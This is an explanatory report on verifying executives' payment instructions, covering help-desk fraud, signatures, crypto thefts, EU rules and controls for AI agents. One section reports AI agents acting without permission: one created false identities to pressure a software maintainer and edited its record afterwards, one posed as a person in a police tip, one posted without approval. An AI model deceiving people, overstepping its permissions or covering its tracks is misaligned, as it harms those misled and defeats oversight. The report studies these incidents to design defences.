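The officer is making the check because the email may be false, so what matters to her is how likely a thief who controls the email is to control the chat account too. That chance is 1 in 100 when the channels are independent and about 1 in 2 when they share a login. With the shared login, fixing every other weakness in both channels would reduce the risk that a thief controls both only from 1 in 199 to 1 in 200.

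Two channels can share a weakness that is easy to overlook. An office telephone may run on software that uses the same login as email, or one administrator may be able to reset the logins for both. An AI assistant with access to both the chief executive's email and his messages is also a shared weakness. For each pair of channels, the firm can check whether any single account, device, person or supplier could give someone control of both. A call to a mobile number on a printed list usually shares few weaknesses with company email.

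### Help desks that give away both channels

A help desk can undo this separation because it can reset both the password and the second login step. In July 2025 the cleaning-products company Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over a cyberattack in August 2023. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the allegations.

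Clorox required the help desk to verify callers through a tool called MyID or, if that was unavailable, to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. On August 11, 2023, someone posing as an employee called and said they had no password. The agent replied, "So let me provide the password to you OK?" according to the transcript quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025).

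According to Clorox, in several calls that day the agent also reset the employee's second login step more than once and changed the phone number that received login codes by text. Nobody verified the caller or sent the required alerts to the employee and the employee's manager. The intruder then used the same method to take over an IT security worker's account, which had wider access. Clorox puts its losses at $380 million.

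Cognizant says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, that it performed them reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was to blame. No court has yet decided whose account is right. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* reports that the court treated password and login resets as critical security functions and rejected the idea that they were low-level administrative work.

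Clorox's fallback questions might have stopped this caller, who apparently never had to answer them. They would be poor protection against an AI agent with access to an employee's mail, because it could find the manager's name there. Changing the phone number may have been the most serious mistake, because any later check by text message would have gone to the intruder. NIST treats such a change as registering a new device, which has its own safeguards.

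When a caller claims to be a leader or administrator, the help desk should hang up and call the number on file. If the leader has lost that phone, he can appear in person, or two colleagues who know him can come to the desk while he joins by video call. A video call alone would be too weak, so they should also ask him for a code from his card. The alerts that Clorox required are easy to send and worth sending, but an intruder in the employee's mailbox can delete the copy sent there, so the manager's copy matters more.

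### How often staff call back, and whether it works

In the AFP survey of 465 treasury staff, 94 percent said their organization verifies transfer requests by calling the payee at a number from official records. Respondents rated this the most effective of eight measures against business email compromise, with 63 percent calling it very effective. Requiring senior managers to approve transfers above a certain amount was equally common, but only 52 percent called it very effective. Passcodes known to both parties were less common, at 42 percent.

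These figures are people's opinions of their own procedures, and they concern calls to payees, not to leaders. They also don't show how often staff skip the call or dial the number in the email. Nobody seems to have published how many callbacks were required, how many were made, and how many false orders were caught.

A firm can partly measure how well its staff catch fake orders by sending them harmless test orders. If they stop 45 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 90 percent, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 79 to 96 percent. Some of the test orders should look ordinary, because staff who expect a test may check only the strange ones.

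Insurance claims give some indirect evidence for confirming large payments by phone. CFO Dive (2026) reports that payment transfer fraud rose from 2.9 to 9.2 percent of insured losses at the insurer Resilience over two years, while the number of such claims fell. Resilience believes thieves are making fewer but larger attempts, which would make these calls more worthwhile.

In one of Resilience's cases, a finance chief joined a Microsoft Teams call with what sounded like the chief executive and an outside lawyer. Both voices were cloned. The finance chief authorized a transfer for an urgent acquisition, and the bank later recovered the money. Resilience concluded that calling the chief executive back at a known number could have prevented the fraud. That seems right, because the call would have reached the person the thieves were imitating.

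### When the person who answers has been deceived

A callback to the deceived finance chief himself would only have confirmed the transfer, as it would have with Fideuram's chairman.

In March 2018, Dertje Meijer, head of the Dutch arm of the cinema group Pathé, received emails in the name of the French parent company's chief executive, asking for €826,521 toward a secret acquisition in Dubai. *Details of Pathé Nederland's €19.2M Loss to "CEO-fraud" Revealed* (von Sychowski, 2018) reports that she was told to reply only to his "personal" email address. *Internet con men ripped off Pathe NL for €19m in sophisticated fraud* (Dutch News, 2018) reports that she forwarded the correspondence to her finance chief, Edwin Slutter, with the comment "strange don't you think?", and that he also found the process curious.

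They had consulted each other, as dual approval is meant to ensure, but both were relying on the same emails. Meijer asked for a telephone call, but the fraudsters replied by email that a call would breach the standards of KPMG, the accounting firm supposedly handling the deal. By March 27 the Dutch company had paid €19,244,304. The next day the real head office asked why the company had been drawing on the group's shared cash, and a telephone conversation exposed the fraud.

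The officer can guard against this by asking the leader, once he has confirmed the order, whether anyone asked him to give it. If he names someone, she calls that person at a number on file and asks the same question, and she continues until someone says the order began with them. At Pathé, a clerk who called Meijer would have learned that the request came from Paris, and a second call would have reached a chief executive who knew nothing about Dubai. If the supposed originator won't take a call, she should hold the payment.

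## Signing instructions so that forgery and alteration show

A digital signature lets the finance officer's computer check every character of an order in a fraction of a second, at any hour, while a callback relies on two people reading an account number to each other correctly. But the computer can check only the text and the key used to sign it, so the firm also has to control who uses the key and what they see when they sign.

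### Signing a payment order step by step

Suppose the chief executive orders a payment of €2 million to a new supplier. His device first runs the order through a *hash function*, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called the *hash*. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 binary digits. If someone changes one digit of the account number, about half of these digits change. Nobody knows a practical way to find two orders with the same hash.

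The device then combines the hash with a *private key*, a secret number that only the device should hold, to produce the signature. The officer's computer holds the matching *public key*, which the firm can give to anyone. The computer hashes the order it received, uses the public key to work out which hash the signature belongs to, and compares the two hashes.

RSA, a widely used signature method, does this with remainders. In a toy version, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. If the order's hash is 14, the device divides 14⁷, or 105,413,504, by 33 and gets a remainder of 20, which is the signature. To check the signature, the officer's computer divides 20³, or 8,000, by 33. The remainder is 14, the same as the hash of the order she received, so nobody has changed the order.

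Suppose a thief alters one digit of the account number, and the altered order has a hash of 27. The signature still gives 14, so the check fails. To make it pass, the thief would need a signature that gives 27, and he can't compute one without the private key. In the toy version he could easily find the key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use a number of more than 600 digits, and they are secure only as long as nobody can factor it.

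A thief can copy a signed order for €50,000 and send it ten times, and every copy will have a valid signature. The signed text should include a serial number, and the receiving system should refuse any number it has already accepted. The signed text should also include an expiry time, so that nobody can hold an order back and use it months later, and the name of the intended recipient, so that an order to one subsidiary won't be accepted by another.

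Two copies of an instruction that arrive at the same instant could both be accepted if the system checks the serial number on both before recording it as used. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) describes a system that prevents this by checking the number, marking it as used and deducting the amount from a spending limit in one indivisible step. In 20 trials of 64 simultaneous requests each, the test program never exceeded its limit.

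### Who or what used the key

A valid signature proves that a particular key signed the text and that the text hasn't changed since. It shows that the order came from the chief executive only if nobody else can use that executive's key, and even then it doesn't prove that the executive read the order or meant it.

The officer also needs the right public key. If a thief replaces the chief executive's public key in the company directory with his own, his forgeries will pass verification and the real orders will fail. The officer and the chief executive can exchange keys in person, and the firm should treat any later change of key as a critical instruction.

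If the private key is a file on the chief executive's laptop, malware or an AI agent that controls the laptop can sign as him. A *hardware key*, a small device that keeps the private key inside, makes this harder because it signs only when somebody touches it or, on some models, when it recognizes a fingerprint. Software can't supply either, so a touch shows that a person was there, and a fingerprint ties the signature to someone enrolled on the device.

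Most hardware keys have no screen, so the person touching one can't tell what it is about to sign. If the same key can sign both logins and payment orders, an AI agent could wait until the chief executive expects to log in and then send the key a payment order instead. A login also opens a session that may last all day, and the agent can act within it. Each critical order should require a new touch on a key used only for such orders.

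If the firm wants an agent to send orders, the agent should have its own key and a delegation credential. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a similar legal scheme in which digital certificates would tie an AI's actions to a human owner.

### What email authentication covers

Most email already carries a kind of signature, but it belongs to a *domain*, the part of an address after the @ sign. Three standards work together:

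| Standard | What the receiving server checks | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Whether the sending server is on a list that the domain publishes | It tests a return address that readers don't normally see, and forwarded mail often fails |
| DKIM | Whether a domain's digital signature matches the text and main headers | The signing domain can differ from the one in the "From" line, and a footer added on the way can break the signature |
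| DMARC | Whether the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | A thief can set up all three standards for a lookalike domain |

DMARC also lets a domain's owner ask other servers to deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails. A firm that leaves this setting at "deliver" will get reports about forgeries in its name, but the forgeries may still reach their targets.

With strict settings, these standards stop a stranger from putting the firm's exact domain in the "From" line. They can't distinguish the chief executive from a thief or an AI agent using his mailbox, because the firm's server adds the DKIM signature automatically.

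### Bybit's signers approved a different transaction

On February 21, 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion, even though the signatures it used belonged to individual people. The money was in a wallet that released funds only after at least three authorized people had signed. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by another company, Safe.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the theft. The thieves used a Safe developer's compromised machine to add code to the website. The code did nothing until one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer from this wallet. Then it saved a copy of the transfer, sent a different transaction to the signer for signature, and attached the resulting signature to the saved copy. The next signer therefore saw the same routine transfer. The transaction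 they had all signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the thieves, who then emptied the wallet.

Nobody broke the cryptography or stole a signer's key. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to the security firm CertiK, he said that the web address and the transaction on the site looked correct, and that he hadn't checked the data on his hardware device before signing.

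He might not have caught the attack even if he had checked. Rivas and colleagues compared how the two transactions would look on a hardware device and found that both were mostly long strings of code. The most important difference was one field that read 1 instead of 0, and Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with a 1 there the month before.

Requiring three signers gave little protection because all of them relied on the same website. But if Rivas and colleagues are right about what the later signers saw, the first signature didn't match the transfer on their screens. A program outside the thieves' control could have detected the mismatch and raised an alarm before the second person signed. Safe has since added a check of this kind to its servers.

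### A display that the sending system does not control

If the same computer prepares an order, displays it and has it signed, whoever controls the computer can show the signer one order and have him sign another. The signer must therefore see exactly what he is signing on a display that the sending system doesn't control. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) makes this argument for cryptocurrency wallets. Malware on a computer can alter both the website and a wallet program on the same machine so that they show the same false information. A separate device with its own screen lets the user notice a difference between what it shows and what the computer shows.

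The signers at Bybit had a separate screen, but they also needed to understand what it showed. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) showed simulated signature requests to 30 people, most of them experienced wallet users. Forty percent would have signed a phishing request. About 43 percent would have signed a request from a suspicious contract, the same share as for an ordinary spending request. In a later experiment with 128 people, those who saw a plain-language explanation of each request were better at spotting risky ones and found the task less tiring.

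A company payment is easier to display than a cryptocurrency transaction, because the chief executive's device needs to show only the payee, the account number, the amount, any condition and the expiry time. The device should derive these details from the data it is about to sign, and refuse to sign anything it can't display in full. The payment key should also be unable to sign other kinds of order, such as a change to the list of approvers. Rivas and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Bybit, which used a wallet with far more functions than it needed.

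The chief executive then has to check the device's screen against a source other than the email that asked him to sign, such as the signed contract or a list of approved payees that he can't edit himself. If a thief has changed the account number on the supplier's invoice, the invoice and the device will still match.

A phone can serve as the second display if it receives the order directly from the bank or the payment system. The phone doesn't help if one AI assistant can operate both it and the computer.

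### Codes tied to the amount and payee in EU law

European banking rules already apply much of this to electronic payments. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code that authenticates the payment must be specific to both. Syed and colleagues note that any change to either must invalidate the code, a requirement known as *dynamic linking*. A customer might see "€2,000,000 to Example Supplies" in a banking app and approve it with a fingerprint. If malware on the customer's computer then substitutes another payee, the code no longer matches and the bank must reject the payment. Under Article 4, a bank may accept each code only once.

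When a firm approves a batch of payments together, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees, so the signer may see only a total and a long list. Article 17 also lets banks skip these authentication steps for dedicated corporate payment systems, if the national authority is satisfied that the systems are equally secure. A firm should therefore ask its bank which of its payments carry such codes. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a new Payment Services Regulation kept the requirement to link the code to the amount and payee.

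Dynamic linking wouldn't have stopped the transfers at Fideuram, because the bank's staff knew the amounts and payees and believed the purchase was real.

### When a machine signs for anyone with access

Large firms often let software sign payments because nobody could read thousands a day. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than four times the loss at Bybit. According to the company's report, summarized in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the thieves infected an engineer's computer through a fake job interview, then used it and an internal AI tool to take over two wallet developers' systems. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs Binance's transfers.

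In its early statements, Binance reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. The thieves didn't need one, since the signing service signed what they sent it. An AI agent with similar access to a company's payment system could do the same.

Syed and colleagues designed their system to prevent this theft. The customer confirms the payee and amount to a separate service, which signs a record of them. Before the signing service releases a signature, independent software decodes the proposed transfer and compares it with that record. A thief who controls the ordinary payment system can propose a false transfer but can't get it signed. In a company, the chief executive would confirm the order on his own device, and the payment system could not create or edit his confirmation.

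Their test program refused all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. They built it to test the rules, using artificial records and no real customers or transfers, and they don't claim it would have stopped the Binance theft. When they tested what happens if thieves take over the service that records customers' wishes, false requests passed, but a separate spending limit capped the loss. So a firm that signs every order still needs cumulative limits.

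### Bangladesh Bank's missing records

Alteration can also hide a false order after it has been sent. In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. They used SWIFT, a network for payment messages between banks, to send orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept some of its money. According to BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016), the thieves tried to take $951 million, and $81 million was still missing that April.

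In a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), the New York Fed said the orders "were fully authenticated by the SWIFT messaging system." This was correct in that the orders came through Bangladesh Bank's connection and arrived as the thieves had written them, but nobody with authority at the bank had sent them.

The thieves' malware then altered the bank's records. It could delete outgoing orders from the database, intercept the messages that confirmed them and change the account balances in the logs (Reuters, in Fortune, 2016). SWIFT's software also sent confirmations to a printer, but the malware overwrote the files before they printed (SecurityWeek).

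An employee told BloombergQuint that in eight years he had never read the confirmations on the monitor, even when the printer was down. Reading them might not have helped, because the same compromised system fed both the printer and the monitor, and the malware could tamper with the output of either.

People outside the bank stopped most of the theft. Finextra's *Poor spelling thwarts Bangladesh Bank hackers* reports that the thieves misspelled "foundation" as "fandation" in a payee's name, and that Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, asked about it. The New York Fed stopped further payments worth up to $870 million after noticing how many were going to private recipients instead of banks. According to Fortune (2016), it had also asked Bangladesh Bank on February 4 and again on February 5 what the payments were for. Such questions need to be sent by a route the thieves don't control,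 since malware that can hide a confirmation can also hide a query.

Serial numbers make deleted orders easier to find if the recipient keeps its own list. Suppose a firm has sent its bank 200 numbered orders. A thief sends numbers 201 to 235 and deletes them from the firm's records. The firm then numbers its next genuine order 201, and the bank refuses it as a repeat. If the thief also moves the firm's counter forward, the firm's records have a gap from 201 to 235. Either way, the firm discovers the theft late, so the bank should also send a daily list of orders to someone whose computer isn't connected to the payment system.

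### AI between the speaker and the listener

AI can alter a spoken instruction while two real people are talking. In 2024, researchers at IBM demonstrated software that intercepted a live conversation, transcribed it and used a language model to detect bank account numbers. When a speaker gave one, the software substituted another number in a clone of that speaker's voice. The rest of the conversation was genuine, so each person heard the other respond naturally.

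This is a problem for callbacks. Suppose the officer has received an altered order and calls the chief executive to check it. She reads out the thief's account number, but the software replaces it with the supplier's real number before he hears it. He checks the number he heard against the contract and truthfully tells her that it is right. To do this, the thief would need control of one of their phones or of the calling service, which is harder than sending an email. For the largest payments, they can avoid the risk by having the chief executive read the account number on his own device and sign it. The call then serves only to confirm that he meant to give the order.

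Written instructions can change even when no one is trying to steal money. The chief executive might write, "Pay the supplier €2 million once the legal department has approved the contract." An AI assistant summarizes his messages for the officer and tells her to pay the supplier €2 million. The summary contains nothing false, but it omits the condition that the legal department must approve the contract first.

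Research on other kinds of text suggests this worry is realistic. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. The models often dropped details that limited a finding, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain overly broad claims. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate texts back and forth repeatedly, and the distortions built up. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and a payment order is much simpler than a scientific paper.

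Even a low error rate matters if a message passes through several assistants. If each assistant preserves a condition 99 percent of the time, the condition survives all five assistants in a chain about 95 percent of the time (0.99⁵), so about one message in 20 would lose it.

### Comparing the text with the signed original

If an assistant rewrites a signed order, the signature no longer verifies, but that helps only if someone still has the original. The firm can attach the signed order to every summary and forwarded copy, and set the officer's payment system to take the payee, account number, amount and conditions only from the original. The officer can still read the summary to find out what the order is about.

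Any change to a message changes its hash, so correcting a comma causes the same failure as changing an account number. If the mail system adds a footer to each message, staff will see failed signatures every day and learn to ignore them. Putting the binding facts in a form with separate fields and signing the form helps. Software can then compare each field with the message the officer received and show her what differs, such as a condition missing from the summary. An instruction that doesn't fit a form, such as a dismissal or a press statement, needs a signature on the full text, and staff should open that text before acting.

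A missing signature has to count as a failure too. A thief who can't forge one may send an unsigned order and claim that the signing system is down. If the firm requires signatures on critical instructions, staff should hold any unsigned ones and call the leader.

### Replacing keys and algorithms

These signatures depend on mathematics that somebody may break. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, which rely on different mathematics chosen to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

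*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they have not published their methods, and the statement doesn't name the algorithms. A firm therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect its signatures. In the worst case, someone could forge the chief executive's signature without his hardware key, and the officer's computer would accept it. A callback would still expose the forgery, which is a good reason to keep callbacks for critical instructions even when every order is signed.

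The firm can start by listing everything that relies on a signature, including payment approvals, logins, DKIM and software updates, and asking each supplier when it will switch to a new signature method. During the change, the firm can sign each critical order with both the old method and the new one. The receiving system must reject the order unless both signatures are valid, because if it accepted either one alone, a forger would only have to break the weaker method.

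Someone who learns in 2028 to forge an old type of signature could produce an "order" dated 2025. To guard against this, the firm can compute hashes of its archived orders now, sign the list of hashes with a new method and leave a copy with its auditor.

Keys also need replacing for ordinary reasons, such as a lost device or a leader's departure, and the firm should practice canceling them quickly. According to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), Binance lost time during the theft because it had to work out how to revoke access while money was leaving.

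Changing the signing algorithm may require replacing every leader's hardware key within a few months, because some older devices can't run the new algorithm. During the changeover, an impostor could ask the help desk to register a "replacement" key in a leader's name. Leaders should therefore collect their new devices in person, and the old key should approve the new one if it still works.

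## Tracing instructions that AI agents send from a leader's own accounts

An AI agent with access to a chief executive's mailbox can send orders from his real account without forging anything. When he sets up the agent, he logs in to his mail provider and allows the agent to read and send mail. The provider then issues a *token*, a long code that the agent's software presents instead of his password. If the agent emails an order to the finance officer, the order therefore passes every sender check, and it may be a reply in a conversation that the chief executive began himself.

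If an officer replies to an instruction to ask whether the leader is sure, an AI agent using the leader's account can read and answer the question. Calling the leader would reveal that the agent sent the instruction, but staff don't call about routine instructions. Anyone who investigates later will also want to know which messages the leader wrote. The firm therefore needs messages and records that show whether each instruction came from a leader or from software acting for one.

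### From inbox assistants to executive clones

Leaders themselves give most of these agents access to their accounts. An inbox assistant may only write drafts, which the leader reads and sends. It may also send some replies alone, such as accepting meetings or chasing late reports, under a rule that the leader set once, without the leader deciding on each message. The officer can't tell from an email how much freedom the assistant has.

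An executive clone is software that imitates a particular leader with that leader's permission, usually after training on their speeches and meetings. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, released an AI avatar of himself in 2021. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has also released one, and Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, has experimented with the technology. Startups such as Delphi and Tavus sell tools for building clones. Executives have used them to present financial updates, attend meetings and handle routine communication with staff. A clone gives instructions when it does something like approve expense claims, rather than only read out quarterly results.

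To find out what people expect of such clones, Hu and colleagues held six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers, all 45 or younger. Each participant wrote a short story about a workplace where a clone stood in for a manager, and the group then discussed it in character. The study therefore records hopes and fears rather than experience with real clones.

They imagined clones attending meetings, passing information up and down the hierarchy, approving invoices and leave, and coaching more staff than a manager has time for. One manager thought a clone would carry more weight than a human assistant because "it's your leader's clone, not another person who might distort information." If he is right, staff may be less likely to question a mistaken order from a clone than the same order from a human assistant.

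Workers also said they often couldn't tell whether a message came from the manager or the clone. Managers worried about the same confusion, and one imagined returning to work to find "you've carried a lot of blame for things your agent said."

### What agents have done without permission

The most detailed record of agents deceiving people on their own initiative comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, it ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a public software project. It then created false identities and used them to press the human maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to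 make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. A firm can't use these rates to predict how an office assistant will behave, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. An error in some prompts also made the task look impossible to finish without breaking the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to finish the task properly.

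Experts disagree about what to make of this. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She puts more emphasis on the people who equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research group Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers have taken useful steps that nobody authorized. An office assistant may be told to get a payment approved, and a reluctant finance officer would then be an obstacle, much as the maintainer was, even though the assistant has no instruction to hack and Mitchell's explanation is reassuring on that point. An agent in the chief executive's mailbox could pressure the finance officer without inventing a false identity.

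Less dramatic cases have occurred outside cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data and tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behavior to what it calls "persistence," meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

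On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filed a tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model presented itself as a person who might know something about a case. Anthropic told the police nearly twelve weeks later, and they found the tip in their records, marked as spam.

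An incident at Meta in March 2026 comes closest to a false instruction inside a company. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours engineers could access sensitive company and user data they had no permission to see. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

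None of these agents gave an order in a leader's name. But at Meta, a colleague acted on the agent's post even though it was only advice. The same post from a chief executive's account would probably have met even less resistance.

### Giving each agent its own identity

A firm's first step is to give each agent its own account and signing key, never the leader's. An invoice assistant, for example, might send email from an invoice-assistant address at the firm's domain. Staff can then see which messages come from the agent, the logs record it under its own name, and the firm can shut it down without locking the chief executive out of his email.

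*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9 percent of organizations treat AI agents as separate identities. Another 45.6 percent run them on shared keys, and others let them use a person's credentials. When agents share a key, the organization can't even tell from the key which agent acted. In AISI's tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so an account name no longer identified the agent using it.

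*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that puts people and agents in strictly separate classes, checks each class differently, and ties every agent to a responsible person for a limited time. The design does not cover stolen employee credentials, so it would treat an agent that logs in with the chief executive's password as the chief executive. Separate identities help only if the firm also removes the agent's access to the chief executive's account.

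The firm also can't predict much about what an agent will do from its identity. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, and that someone can change an agent's instructions without changing its key. The firm therefore needs to limit what the agent may do as well as identify it.

### Writing the delegation credential

The delegation credential sets those limits. The chief executive signs it, and the systems that receive the agent's orders check it. A credential for the invoice assistant might read as follows.

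| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | The invoice assistant, identified by its public key |
| Granted by | The chief executive, who answers for how the agent uses it |
| Purpose | Paying invoices from suppliers on the approved list |
| Limits | €10,000 a payment and €60,000 a month |
| Period | January 1 to March 31 |
| Passing powers to other agents | Not allowed |
| Cancellation | By the chief executive or the head of risk, at any time |

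A leader can't delegate powers that he doesn't have. If the firm's rules let him commit €500,000 alone, a credential that lets his AI agent commit €2 million is invalid, even if he signed it. Issuing or widening a credential is a critical instruction, like any other change to the checking rules.

A short expiry date on an agent's credential limits the damage if everyone forgets the agent exists. But a leader who has to renew twenty credentials every week will soon renew them without reading them. Three months seems reasonable for a credential that covers invoices. A credential for a single acquisition could expire the day the deal closes.

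Some agents hand parts of their work to other agents. Each handover should narrow the powers passed on, a rule known as *scope attenuation*. For example, an assistant that may spend €10,000 on any approved supplier could let a second agent pay €8,400 to one of them. To check the second agent's order, the payment system has to trace that agent's powers back through the assistant to the chief executive. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed standard exists for checking such chains, so for now it is safer for a firm to forbid agents from handing over payment powers.

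The limits have to work even if the agent ignores them. AISI (2026) similarly concluded from its own incident that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An instruction to spend no more than €10,000 relies on the agent to comply, so the payment system should enforce the limit, and the agent shouldn't be able to change that system.

### Labels and the leader's touch

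The firm can also label messages from agents. A useful label shows whether the leader approved the message or never saw it, for instance "Sent by the invoice assistant under a standing rule. The chief executive has not read this message." The mail server should add the label, since an agent that writes its own labels could leave one off.

Meta had a security incident even though its agent's label worked as intended. A Meta spokesperson said the employee dealing with the agent knew it was a bot, partly because of a disclaimer in the footer, according to Futurism's *Panic Stations*. A label is more useful when it triggers a rule, for example that staff never act on a critical instruction from an agent until a person confirms it.

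A message that an agent sends through the leader's own login gets no label, because the server identifies the sender as the leader. A missing label therefore isn't evidence that a person wrote the message.

For each critical instruction, the firm can require a new touch on the chief executive's hardware key. An agent can't supply that touch, so it can prepare the order but can't complete it.

Requiring a leader to approve every instruction with a touch would be a mistake. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that a protocol for asking people's consent can keep up with how fast agents act. A leader who receives two hundred requests a day will also approve them by reflex. Participants in the clone workshops suggested also giving workers a protected right to ask for a human. An employee who receives a dismissal notice or an unusual order from a clone could then ask to speak to the manager.

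### Logs that the agent can't edit

Each log entry should record which agent acted, under which credential, what it sent and to whom, when, and whether a person approved it. The log should sit on a system where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. AISI's agent edited its public activity after someone challenged it, so a firm can't assume that an agent will leave an unflattering record unchanged.

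The firm can make tampering visible by including in each entry the hash of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log could recompute the later hashes, so the firm should also send the newest hash to its auditor every day. The auditor can then show that a rewritten log differs from the one that existed on that date.

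Somebody also has to read the log. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests began on July 25, and the institute discovered them on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but it had no monitoring built to watch the tests as they ran. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the lack of monitoring was the common factor in AISI's incident and earlier ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

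### Following an invoice through the chain

Suppose that in February an approved supplier bills the firm €8,400. The invoice assistant has already paid out €41,000 that month. The order goes through these steps:

1. The assistant prepares a payment order, signs it with its own key and attaches the number of its credential.
2. The payment system checks the signature and confirms that nobody has canceled the credential.
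3. It finds the supplier on the approved list. The payment is below €10,000 and would bring the month's total to €49,400, below €60,000.
4. It sends the payment and reports it to the finance officer, labeled as the assistant's work under a standing rule.
5. The log records the order, the credential and the result of each check.

The officer can now answer the four questions. The order came from the assistant, arrived unchanged, and was within the powers that the chief executive had granted. The chief executive had set the rule, but he had not seen the invoice or decided on this payment himself.

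The same afternoon, the assistant orders a €2 million payment to a new supplier. The order exceeds both limits and the supplier isn't on the list, so the payment system holds it and sends the details to the chief executive's own device. If he wants the payment, he approves it there with a touch, and the officer still makes her callback and gets a second approval. If he knows nothing about it, he learns that something is wrong with his assistant before any money moves.

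The assistant might instead email the officer in the chief executive's name and ask her to pay. The firm can prevent this by removing the assistant's access to his mailbox. If the firm forgets to, the officer still puts the order on hold because it lacks the required touch.

These checks test whether a payment is permitted, not whether the supplier delivered anything, so a false invoice for €8,400 from an approved supplier would pass. But while the limits hold, the assistant can't lose more than €60,000 in a month, and the log records where the money went.

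### Comparing three designs

Firms can build parts of this chain from existing designs. The most familiar is OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users approve an app's access to their accounts. The user agrees to a list of permissions, and the service issues the app a token limited to those permissions. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single handover of powers well, but not a chain of them.

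OAuth can control what an agent does to a mailbox, but its permissions are broad. A typical one lets an app send mail, whether the message is a lunch invitation or an order for €2 million. The token passes only between the agent and the mail provider, so the officer who receives the email never sees it and can't use it to tell whether an agent wrote the message.

In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol for agents that shop. It relies on *mandates*, which are signed statements of what a buyer has authorized. If the buyer is present, he signs a cart mandate that lists the exact goods and price. If he wants the agent to buy later without him, he signs an intent mandate that sets conditions, such as "up to €5,000 of office chairs by Friday." A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

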